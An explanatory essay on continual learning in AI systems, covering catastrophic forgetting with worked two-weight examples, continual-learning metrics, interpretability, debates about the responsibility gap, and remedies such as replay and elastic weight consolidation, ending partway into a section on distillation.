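# Continual learning in AI systems and how to interpret machines that keep changing

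## Learning after deployment, forgetting, and what it means to interpret a machine

Continual learning is the ability of a system to learn from a stream of experience while keeping what it learned before. People do this naturally, but developers train most AI systems, release them, and change nothing inside them until the next version comes out. Researchers working on systems that keep learning in use have to work out where such a system should store what it learns, and how to explain the behaviour of a machine that may work differently next week.

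A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they determine which output a given input produces. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network an example and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the distance between the actual and the desired output. The program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over enormous numbers of examples until the developers stop it. Deployment, the period in which people use the system, normally begins with the weights frozen, which means the network still uses them but they no longer change. *The Future of Continual Learning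 in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes each such model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training.

A frozen language model can still respond to what it reads, so a note at the start of a session will change its answers. But its weights stay the same, so if nobody keeps the note, the next session starts without that information.

### Three kinds of machine

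To send an office's incoming messages to the right departments, a programmer could write rules, such as one that sends any message containing the word "refund" to billing. Such a system is hand-programmed, and anyone who wants to know why a message went to billing can look up the rule. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on interpretability, Beisbart and Räz (2022) write that the creators of a rule-based algorithm fully determine its predictions, while the creators of a learning algorithm specify only how it learns to make them. Expert systems, the large rule collections of early AI, were also hand-programmed. Bell and colleagues note that these systems accumulated knowledge of a domain but took a good deal of manual work to adapt to new information.

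The office could instead train a network on old messages, labelled with the departments that dealt with them, and then freeze its weights. Nobody wrote this network's rules, and its weights don't read like rules, but it no longer changes. Apart from any randomness in how it picks an output, it treats the same message the same way in March and in October, and an investigator who has spent a year studying it is still studying the network the office uses.

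If the network adjusts its weights whenever a clerk moves a message to a different department, its behaviour depends on both its initial training and the messages and corrections it receives in that office, including their order. Two offices that bought identical copies will therefore have different networks a year later.

The third machine is the continual learner. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as incrementally learning from a non-stationary stream of data. "Non-stationary" means the data's distribution shifts over time (the office launches a product and the messages change). "Incrementally" means new learning should add to old learning without overwriting it. *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes the stream as infinite and lists lifelong, sequential and incremental learning as other names for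 the field. Neither definition specifies which part of the system has to change.

The difficulty depends a good deal on how the stream shifts, and van de Ven and colleagues distinguish three cases. In task-incremental learning, the system always has information about which task it faces, like a musician who picks up the violin after learning the piano. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the inputs change, as when a driver meets snow. In class-incremental learning, the number of categories grows, as when an office keeps opening departments, and the system must tell apart things it never encountered together. Bell and colleagues rate this last case the hardest and the closest to real use.

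### Where the forgetting problem came from

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five learning trials of the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, and five trials later, to 1%. After 15 trials, the network could not answer any of the old sums correctly. Researchers in the 1980s had expected new training to disturb old knowledge somewhat, but Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, because the many small weight changes that serve a new task might mostly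 cancel out in their effect on earlier ones.

McCloskey and Cohen compared this with a study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, say) and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. People also forgot the first list, but gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen tested a network on a similar pair of lists, it forgot the first abruptly, and this contrast with people led them to call the forgetting "catastrophic". In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a family of memory models. He also found that as learning went on, the models' ability to tell studied items from new ones declined or fluctuated erratically.

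French attributes forgetting to the way a network stores everything it learns in one set of shared weights. This sharing lets the network generalise from old examples to new ones, but it also means that training on new examples disturbs old answers. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets one task while training on a second can learn both if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

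Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently forgotten. It often relearned very quickly, so a test of outright recall had overstated the damage, though later work found that some forgetting is more severe. Some brains may also be prone to catastrophic forgetting, at least for some kinds of learning. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 no faster than they had adjusted to 8, as if they had forgotten the first lesson, while rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them easily.

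Forgetting is part of an older and more general problem, the stability-plasticity dilemma: a system that learns quickly risks losing what it already knows, but protecting that knowledge makes it learn poorly. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* notes that theorists had stated the dilemma before anyone described catastrophic forgetting, and argues that it shows the need for a balance. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, treat forgetting as one end of a continuum. The other end is entrenchment, where early learning is so firmly fixed that later training hardly changes it. They could move a network along that continuum by changing one number, a constant added to the slope of each unit's response curve during training. Training multiplies each weight change by this slope, which is almost zero when a unit is near its minimum or maximum output, so entrenched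 units barely learn from even a large error. Adding 0.1 to the slope removed the advantage of early-learned items. Without the addition, the advantage returned and catastrophic forgetting was much weaker.

Interest revived around 2013, when two groups showed that modern deep networks forget in the same way. Researchers have since proposed many more remedies, and have found that long training on changing data can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new. Industry practitioners mostly avoid forgetting by retraining the network from scratch on old and new data together, at great expense.

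### Forgetting with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. It takes an input x = (x₁, x₂) and outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the correct output for x = (1, 0) is 1, which the weights w = (1, 0) produce. In task B, the correct output for x = (1, 1) is 0. The weights that solve A give 1 for this input, so training on B must remove an error of 1.

The loss is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)², where y is the desired output. Its gradient is (w·x − y)x, a multiple of the input. Every training step on B therefore moves the weights along (1, 1), changing both by the same amount. Starting from (1, 0), the weights move to (1 − c, −c), where the output on B is 1 − 2c. That output reaches 0 at c = 0.5, so training ends at w = (0.5, −0.5). The output on B is now correct, but the output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

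The two tasks do not conflict, because the weights (1, −1) give 1 on A and 0 on B. Gradient descent on B alone stops at the first solution of B it reaches, which need not be this one. Alternating between the tasks does converge to these weights. After another round of A followed by B, the output on A is 0.75, after the next it is 0.875, and the shortfall from 1 halves with each round. This is a small example of the mixed training that van de Ven and colleagues describe.

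If B's input is instead (0, 1) and its target output is 1, the inputs of A and B are orthogonal, meaning that their product, 1×0 + 0×1, is zero. Training on B then moves the weights only along (0, 1), from (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the output on A remains exactly 1. In general, moving the weights by c times B's input changes the output on A by c times the product of the two inputs. If that product is zero, training on B leaves the output on A unchanged, whatever B's target is.

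Between these cases, the amount forgotten depends on the angle θ between A's input and B's. If B's target is still 0, the output on A after training on B is sin²θ, which is 0.5 at the 45 degrees of the worked example and 1 at 90 degrees. At 10 degrees it is about 0.03, so the model has lost almost all of what it learned from A, even though weights of roughly (1, −5.67) would satisfy both tasks. In this model, forgetting is most severe when a new task's inputs closely resemble the old ones but require a different output.

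*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) works out the general theory for linear models with many tasks. Angles between the tasks govern the forgetting there too. If the tasks may come in any order, some sequences provably produce no forgetting and others produce an arbitrarily high amount. For two ways of ordering the tasks, the paper proves that forgetting cannot be catastrophic. Deep networks follow the rule only loosely, because training alters the internal patterns that reach their later layers. Still, the earliest remedies applied the rule directly by trying to make the internal patterns for different inputs overlap less. French reports that this led to poorer generalisation.

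### Measuring what a learner keeps and loses

The usual measures come from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). A system trains on T tasks in sequence and is tested on all T after each one. R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and these values form a square table called the accuracy matrix. The invented example below has three tasks, and an untrained network would score 0.10 on each.

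| | Test on task 1 | Test on task 2 | Test on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T, i), summed over i = 1 to T

In the table this is (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.94)/3 = 0.73. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the system had learned it:

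BWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to T − 1

Here it is (−0.45 − 0.18)/2, or about −0.32. A large negative value is catastrophic forgetting; a positive one means that later lessons improved earlier skills. Forward transfer measures the head start that earlier tasks give to later ones, with b(i) for the accuracy of an untrained network on task i:

FWT = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], summed over i = 2 to T

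That comes to (0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.075.

Average accuracy can mislead when used alone. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two systems that both average 50% across two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second because it forgot the first, while the other has the reverse scores because it failed to learn the second. Backward transfer alone can also mislead, because a network that never changes scores zero, which indicates no forgetting, even though it has learned nothing new.

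Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's examples, the network reached an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes, accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40, so training longer on each task did more harm to performance on earlier tasks. When the same network was trained on all the examples in shuffled order, it reached an accuracy of 0.83 with one pass and 0.89 with five.

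All of these measures require a list of tasks and a test for each. A deployed system has neither unless someone creates them, and the data it receives may change gradually, with no boundary between tasks.

### What interpreting a machine means

Interpreting a machine means answering someone's question about its behaviour in terms they can understand and use. This definition deliberately leaves open what is to be explained, to whom, and why they want to know. Computer scientists have specified these differently. In Beisbart and Räz's survey, some require that a human be able to understand a system's operations, while others require that we be able to extract knowledge about relationships in the data or the model. There is also no settled distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable". Beisbart and Räz would treat the two terms as synonyms and define both through understanding.

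Audience matters because different people ask different questions. The engineer who built the message sorter asks how it gets from a message to a department. A customer whose complaint went to the wrong desk asks why, and probably wants to know whether there was a good reason, which is closer to a justification than a scientific explanation. Someone deciding whether to install the sorter in a second office needs to know if it will still work there. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that people should pursue goals like these directly and stop worrying about interpretability. Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be useful for many different goals, as money is.

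One might explain three things about the two-weight model after its training on task B. The first is a single output, such as the 0.5 it gives for x = (1, 0), because 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The second is the mechanism, in which the model subtracts its second input from its first and halves the result. The third is what it will do with a new input, such as x = (3, 1), for which it will give 1.

In a model this small, anyone who understands the mechanism can also explain single outputs and predict behavior. In a large network, people may be able to do one of these without the others. The full arithmetic behind one output is available, but no human could follow it in a reasonable time. Many tools therefore explain single outputs without revealing the mechanism. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image that most affected its classification. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist,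 has warned that such after-the-fact explanations are often unreliable. She also points out that a perfectly accurate explanation would duplicate the model, so any explanation that people can use has to simplify, and it may leave out what someone needed to know. People can also predict a model's behavior without understanding its mechanism, as when a clerk who has watched the sorter for a year forecasts its mistakes fairly well.

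Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the mechanisms inside large networks, using a few recurring tools. For each input, the units inside a network take on values called activations. A feature is a pattern or concept that the network represents, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in the space of activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can interpret each one.

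### Two disputes

The first dispute is about where learning after deployment should take place. The research tradition described so far puts it in the weights, and Bell and colleagues argue that updating them remains necessary even for models trained on much of the internet (though they place their greatest hopes in combining several models). A rival approach keeps the weights frozen and gives the model a written memory, made up of notes, records or stored skills that it reads when it acts. Most agents built on language models run frozen, which *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of repeated weight updates. Its own system learns by rewriting files of instructions and code. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports lasting gains from feedback using a similar method. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) explicitly calls this arrangement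 continual learning. Lessons can evidently still interfere with one another when they are stored outside the weights, since the same paper observes that a shared memory can carry a repair rule learned from one kind of programming problem into the instructions for another.

A third camp wants an agent that never stops learning. Its main argument is the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is far larger than any agent in it, so no fixed solution the agent can hold will be the best one. The camps disagree mainly about what a model with fixed weights and a growing external memory cannot do, and whether deployed systems will need to do it.

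The second dispute is over how to explain a machine that keeps changing, and the standard for comparison is the hand-programmed system, whose rules people can read. One approach is to look inside the machine and track its features and computations as they change. The other, the ecological framing, holds that a learner is properly described and explained as one part of a system that includes its environment. The two-weight model supports each view in part. Its current weights, (0.5, −0.5), are enough to compute its output for any input, without any knowledge of its past. But they do not record how they came about or determine what the model will do after its next round of training. Another round on task A would change the weights to (1, −0.5) and raise the output for x = (3, 1) from 1 to 2.5, but predicting this requires knowing which task the model will be trained on next.

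## The case for fixed systems that people wrote and can read

When a hand-programmed system does something odd, people can read its rules to find out why. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes how much control this gives a conventional programmer. She writes the program statement by statement, and anyone can find those statements in the machine's memory. An observer can also follow her explanation and check it. Every error is hers, and she can find and fix it. Expert systems keep most of this advantage because people can read and correct their rules too.

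### A rule trace and a proof

The office's message sorter might consist of three rules, which the program tries in order until one applies:

1. If the message contains "refund", send it to billing.
2. If the message contains "broken", send it to repairs.
3. Send any other message to the front desk.

A customer writes, "My kettle arrived broken and I want a refund." The program can print a trace, a record of the steps that led to its output: it found "refund", applied rule 1, sent the message to billing and stopped. This trace explains the result completely. It also shows how to get a different one, because the message contains "broken" too and would have gone to repairs if rule 2 had come first. Swapping the two rules would redirect only the messages that contain both words.

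A reader can also use the rules to prove things about messages that nobody has sent yet. For example, every message containing "broken" but not "refund" goes to repairs, because rule 1 does not apply to it and rule 2 does. This is a short program proof. It covers an unlimited number of messages, which no amount of testing could do, and it will still hold next year if nobody edits the rules.

Now suppose the office replaces the rules with a small learned system. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, counting each word once, and picks the department with the higher total. (Words outside the table count for nothing, and a message with none of the four goes to the front desk.) Training on old messages produced these invented weights:

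| Word | Billing | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 2.0 | 0 |
| invoice | 1.4 | 0 |
| broken | 0 | 1.5 |
| kettle | 0 | 0.7 |

The kettle message scores 2.0 for billing and 2.2 for repairs, so it goes to repairs. This trace is as complete as the other one. But if a manager asks why "kettle" counts for 0.7, the only answer is that customers who mentioned kettles in the old messages were mostly complaining about faulty ones. Nobody decided on that number, whereas the person who wrote rule 1 could say that the finance department wants to see every refund request.

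The claim about "broken" also holds for the learned system. Without "refund", billing can score at most 1.4, and "broken" alone gives repairs 1.5. So people can prove things about a learned system too, at least when it has only a few weights.

Then a clerk moves the kettle message to billing, and the system learns from the correction by adding 0.1 to the billing weights of "refund", "broken" and "kettle" and subtracting 0.1 from their repairs weights. The kettle message now scores 2.3 for billing and 1.9 for repairs. But the message "The link to my invoice is broken", which used to go to repairs by 1.5 to 1.4, now goes to billing by the same margin. The correction to the kettle message has made the claim false.

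Useful networks have far too many weights for anyone to check like this. Matthias calls them black boxes whose contents people can only infer by trying test inputs, though researchers can now read some features from a network's activations. He adds that if a system keeps learning in use, even test inputs can't fully check what it has stored, because that information keeps changing. The invoice message is a very small example of the difficulty.

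### Turing, Wiener and Samuel on learning machines

Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and can do so only with a struggle.

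He also took up an apparent paradox. If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, how can learning change them? He answered that learning leaves those rules alone and changes lesser ones, which have "only an ephemeral validity". In the message sorter, the instruction to add and subtract 0.1 is permanent and the weights are ephemeral. Someone who knows only the permanent part knows how the sorter learns, but can't tell where it will send tomorrow's messages.

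Turing did not consider this a defect. He suggested that intelligent behaviour consists in departing slightly from the complete discipline of computation. Written rules benefit people only if they can see them, and Turing also warned against expecting written programs to be predictable. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict how it would respond to untried numbers.

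The mathematician Norbert Wiener was much more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed checkers programs that gave numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or lost. A learning version examined the record of past games, found the weights that best matched the wins, and used them in later games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not have fully effective control over them. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine in principle, but they may do so only long after it has finished its job, when criticism is useless.

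This argument about time also applies to programs that don't learn. Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt before he finds out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A one-line program could cause this. Learning makes the problem worse, because the program changes while people are trying to understand it.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

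Samuel is right about the sorter in one sense, since every weight follows from the programmer's update rule and the messages. But the programmer did not supply the messages that arrived after release, and can know that an output follows from the rules without being able to foresee it. Good (1962) thought the saying that computers do only what people program them to do was becoming less convincing. A program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two congruent triangles, and Good thought some such proofs were better than what the programmers would have come up with. Samuel's claim about where behaviour comes from is compatible with Wiener's claim that people may not understand it in time, but Wiener's matters more for preventing accidents.

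### The responsibility gap

Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, based an argument about blame on this loss of foresight. He assumes that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

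Nobody can write such a specification for a machine that learns in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how easy each crossing was, and uses them to judge new ground. It drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. In another case, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but could not have predicted this wait. Learning by trial and error also requires errors, so the wait need not mean the design was flawed. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed, and he calls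 this the responsibility gap. He also thinks we can't escape it by giving up such machines, because simpler programs that people can verify can't do the same work.

One objection is that somebody chose to install the elevator. The manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait but could foresee some failures, and people are often responsible for risks they take without knowing the outcome. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safe system to sell instead. That reply is reasonable for a vehicle on Mars but much weaker for an office that could have kept its three rules.

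The reply also leaves out frozen networks, which can do things nobody knows how to write rules for and still work the same way after release as in testing. One of Matthias's examples, a system that detects lung cancer, doesn't seem to depend on learning in use. Before anyone used it, its makers knowingly accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias says a doctor couldn't check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the machine is meant for places that have no such expert.

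Another objection is that blame and payment are separate matters. A legislature can make manufacturers pay for damage whether or not they were at fault, so victims can still be compensated. In 2004 Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that could apply to machines. This could settle who pays the executive, but not whether anyone wronged him. By 2023, Matthias thought that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules (The Irish Times, 2023).

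The argument shows that when a machine learns while in use, people can lose the control that would make them responsible for a particular output, but I don't think it shows that nobody is responsible for the decision to let the machine learn.

### Large programs that nobody understands

Matthias says that conventional programmers control every detail of a program, but the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had already denied this of large programs. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) starts with two programs that meet the standard. Dendral contained expert knowledge of chemistry, Mathlab contained expert knowledge of applied mathematics, and both rested on explicit theories. Apart from programming errors, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's results was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and could argue about that. But Weizenbaum described many of the programs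 that governments and armies relied on as enormous patchworks of techniques, strung together until they worked. He had in mind the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

Weizenbaum went further in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (Weizenbaum, 1976), an extract from the book, describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe that obeys its laws without fail. But according to *Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986), Weizenbaum also argues, in a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs", that a programmer can get a process to work by trial and error without thoroughly understanding how it works. Evidently, a programmer can have complete control over the rules and still not understand what they do together.

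In the thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) points out that an airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Some systems have evolved for so long that nobody can really claim to be their author. Rosenberg quotes Weizenbaum, who supervised the thesis, as saying that responsibility for what such machines do "has altogether evaporated", so a responsibility gap can open without any machine learning. Proof is of limited help because it covers the program but not the design around it. For instance, the proof about "broken" doesn't show that a message about a broken link should go to repairs.

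Expert systems were supposed to avoid this trouble by keeping their knowledge in separate, readable rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure customers' computer orders. It grew to thousands of rules, and its maintainers had to keep revising them as the products changed. A system like this is hand-programmed but not fixed. Each edit can invalidate earlier checks, as the clerk's correction did, although a person decides on the edit and can read what changed.

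Even a fixed and well-understood program can produce a trace too long to be an explanation. The University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn’t do*, on Weizenbaum's views, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov.

### Dreyfus on what rules leave out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection to written rules, arguing that they could not produce intelligent behaviour. As Grabiner recounts, he held that AI research rested on the false assumption that the mind works on separate bits of information according to formal rules. People can tell what is essential in a situation, and Dreyfus thought this was because they live in the world and have a stake in it. He compared imitating this ability with programs to trying to reach the moon by climbing trees.

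A customer might write, "My kettle is dead and I'd like my money back." The message contains neither "refund" nor "broken", so the program sends it to the front desk. The programmer can add "dead" and "money back" to the rules, but then the program sends a message about a dead phone line to repairs, and further additions cause similar mistakes. Any clerk would understand all of these messages, but probably couldn't write down how.

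AI researchers replied that Dreyfus was offering the kind of impossibility argument that philosophers had once used against the vacuum. Yorick Wilks argued that if we know as little about how people think as Dreyfus claimed, our only evidence that other people think is how they behave, and a machine could pass the same test. Later events have only partly supported Dreyfus. He had mocked a prediction that a computer would soon be world chess champion, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through moves under rules that people wrote. But good machine translation came from networks trained on text, which fits his criticism of written rules better than his pessimism about computers. Rodney Brooks and Philip Agre looked for alternatives in how a machine interacts with its surroundings.

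Matthias makes the narrower, more defensible point that people can train networks to make distinctions, such as recognising distorted letters, for which they can't write the rules themselves. Because no readable program is available for such tasks, the choice is between learned systems.

### What comes from writing and what comes from fixity

People who write a system's rules by hand can explain what each rule is for, in words their colleagues use. The developers of a frozen network can say what they trained it to do, but nobody chose the individual weights. Hand-written systems gradually lose this advantage as they grow, as people patch them and as the original programmers leave.

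The trace is short and the proof is easy more because the system is small than because people wrote it. The four-word learned system also had a short trace and an easy proof, while Deep Blue, which people wrote, produced traces far too long to follow.

Other advantages come only from the system staying the same. Test results, proofs and records of past failures all still apply to the system in use, whether it is a frozen network or the three rules. Either may work badly once customers start to write about other things, but an investigator can still rerun an old message and find out what went wrong. With a system that keeps learning, this is possible only if someone saves a copy of its weights before each update.

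## The case for changing the weights after deployment

An office that freezes the weights of its message sorter can rely on old test results, but the sorter will repeat its mistakes until somebody replaces it. Researchers who want deployed systems to keep changing their weights argue that neither a written memory nor a new model every few months can supply everything a system needs to learn.

Part of their argument is about skills that nobody can write down as rules, such as the clerk's ability to recognise a complaint in almost any wording. A written memory can hold examples as well as rules, and a frozen model can often imitate an example it reads. But the model has to reread the example every time, and it can read only a limited amount at once. For *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected Wikipedia articles about 2025 natural disasters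 that totalled about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than their model could read at once.

The other part of the case is cost. In their survey *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it prohibitively expensive to repeat a large language model's initial training whenever the world changes. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a smaller case, a language model that turns requests into settings for a computing platform. New kinds of request appear, and the best settings for old requests change as prices and workloads drift. Each new training example requires a search for the right settings, so examples arrive in small batches. Retraining on all past data after every batch would exceed the platform's budget. Cost is a good argument against full retraining, but it doesn't rule out small updates that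 engineers run and test before release.

Not everything belongs in the weights. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies assistants that pick up facts from the people they serve. It recommends looking up facts in stored documents if they change often, must be traceable to a document, or may need to be removed. It considers changing the weights worth the risk for stable facts that the assistant uses constantly. In its experiments, learning updates lowered retention of other facts by 3 to 4 points. The two approaches can also work together, since *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds signs that weight updates can improve how an agent uses the experience kept in its context.

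### Replay

Replay keeps some old examples, or generates imitations of them, and mixes them into the new training. If a share ρ of the examples is old, the program minimises

(1 − ρ) × L_new + ρ × L_old

where L_new and L_old are the average losses on new and old examples. In the two-weight model, any ρ between 0 and 1 leads to (1, −1), the only weights at which both losses are zero. All the weights may change, at every training step, and the signal is the same as in ordinary training. The costs are storage for the old examples and the extra computation to train on them again.

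*HINT-WAM* (2026) suggests how much replay can matter. After several robot-control models trained only on a new set of tasks, their average success on four older sets fell from 96.55% to below 45%. With replay, the paper's own training method came within 1.5% of the original model's performance on those sets.

Replaying even a few old examples helps a network retain what it learned. In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), a network that predicts the airflow around cars first learned from about 330 designs and then adapted to 31 cases of a new kind. Compared with adaptation without replay, replaying a tenth of the old designs reduced errors on 45 unseen designs of the old kind by 16% to 21%. Replaying half reduced them by 30% to 35%, and replaying all by 36% to 42%. The first tenth therefore gave close to half of the full benefit, and how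 many designs the researchers kept mattered more than which ones.

*Frozen in Time* (2026) reports something similar for a physics model that moved from simulated flow around a cylinder to measurements of real flow. Without replay, the model lost its skill on the simulations within 20 passes through the new data and never recovered it. Mixing in even a small share of simulated data largely restored that skill, but a larger share of old data isn't always better. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeatedly retrained a driving model on its failures. The loss on the original task rose by 4.3% when half the training data came from that task, by 4.6% when 67% did, and by 5.4% when 80% did.

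Reusing old data requires storing it, and a developer may no longer have it or may not be allowed to keep it. Chen, Sun and colleagues' survey counts these as the method's main weaknesses. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) reduces the storage by computing a handful of examples that would push the weights in about the same direction as training on all the data so far. Its method beat its competitors on average across five text-classification datasets, but people use language models for much more than classifying text.

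### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, needs no old examples once training on the old task is over. The program instead records each weight's value and estimates how much the old task depends on it. It then trains on the new task with an added penalty for moving the important weights:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

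Here L_B is the loss on the new task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is an estimate of the weight's importance. It is the squared slope of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to that weight, averaged over the old task's data. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs on more important weights. The method requires storing two extra numbers per weight and estimating importance at the end of each task.

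In the two-weight model, treating the output as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1 makes the importance of a weight the average square of its input. Task A's only input is (1, 0), so the first weight has importance 1 and the second has 0. The loss for task B becomes

½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

This is zero at (1, −1) for any positive λ. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.5, the first step goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), where training on B alone would stop. B's error is now zero, but the first weight is 0.5 below its old value, so the spring pulls it back and the next step leads to (0.75, −0.5). B's error returns and pushes the second weight down, to (0.75, −0.625). Training continues towards (1, −1), which satisfies both tasks.

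The method does this well only because task A depends on a single weight. Suppose the model learns the tasks in the opposite order, starting from (0, 0). Those weights already give the correct output of 0 for B's input (1, 1). B depends only on the sum of the weights, so one can rise without harm if the other falls by the same amount. A full table of importances would record this in its off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs of weights. But a network with a billion weights would need a billion times a billion entries, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight. Here it assigns importance 1 to both weights and resists any change to either.

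When the model then trains on A, the second weight stays at 0 and the first stops at 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model outputs 0.5 on both tasks, although A requires 1 and B requires 0. A larger λ reduces the error on B but increases the error on A by the same amount, because the two errors always add up to 1. With the full table, the penalty would be (λ/2)(w₁ + w₂)², and training would reach (1, −1), which solves both tasks. The diagonal approximation therefore fails when an old skill depends on combinations of weights, as skills in large networks generally do. The estimates can also go out of date, because they describe the network at its old weights.

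In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this kind of weighted change predicts forgetting. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, using several methods, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task, had an R² of 0.58, meaning it accounted for 58% of the variation in forgetting. Large changes to the weights sometimes did no harm, and small ones sometimes did a lot. A measure of how much the network's outputs had changed had an R² of 0.96. Even if weight change is a poor guide across training methods, penalizing it could still reduce forgetting within one method.

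### Forgetting less by training on the model's own outputs

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. To prevent forgetting, the developer can use an earlier version of the model as the teacher. Training then penalises changes to the model's outputs but doesn't directly restrict its weights. The developer has to save a copy of the old model, run it on each example, and choose inputs for which the old outputs are worth preserving. In the two-weight model, the old output for task B's input is 1, which is the error that training has to remove, so reproducing it would prevent the model from learning task B.

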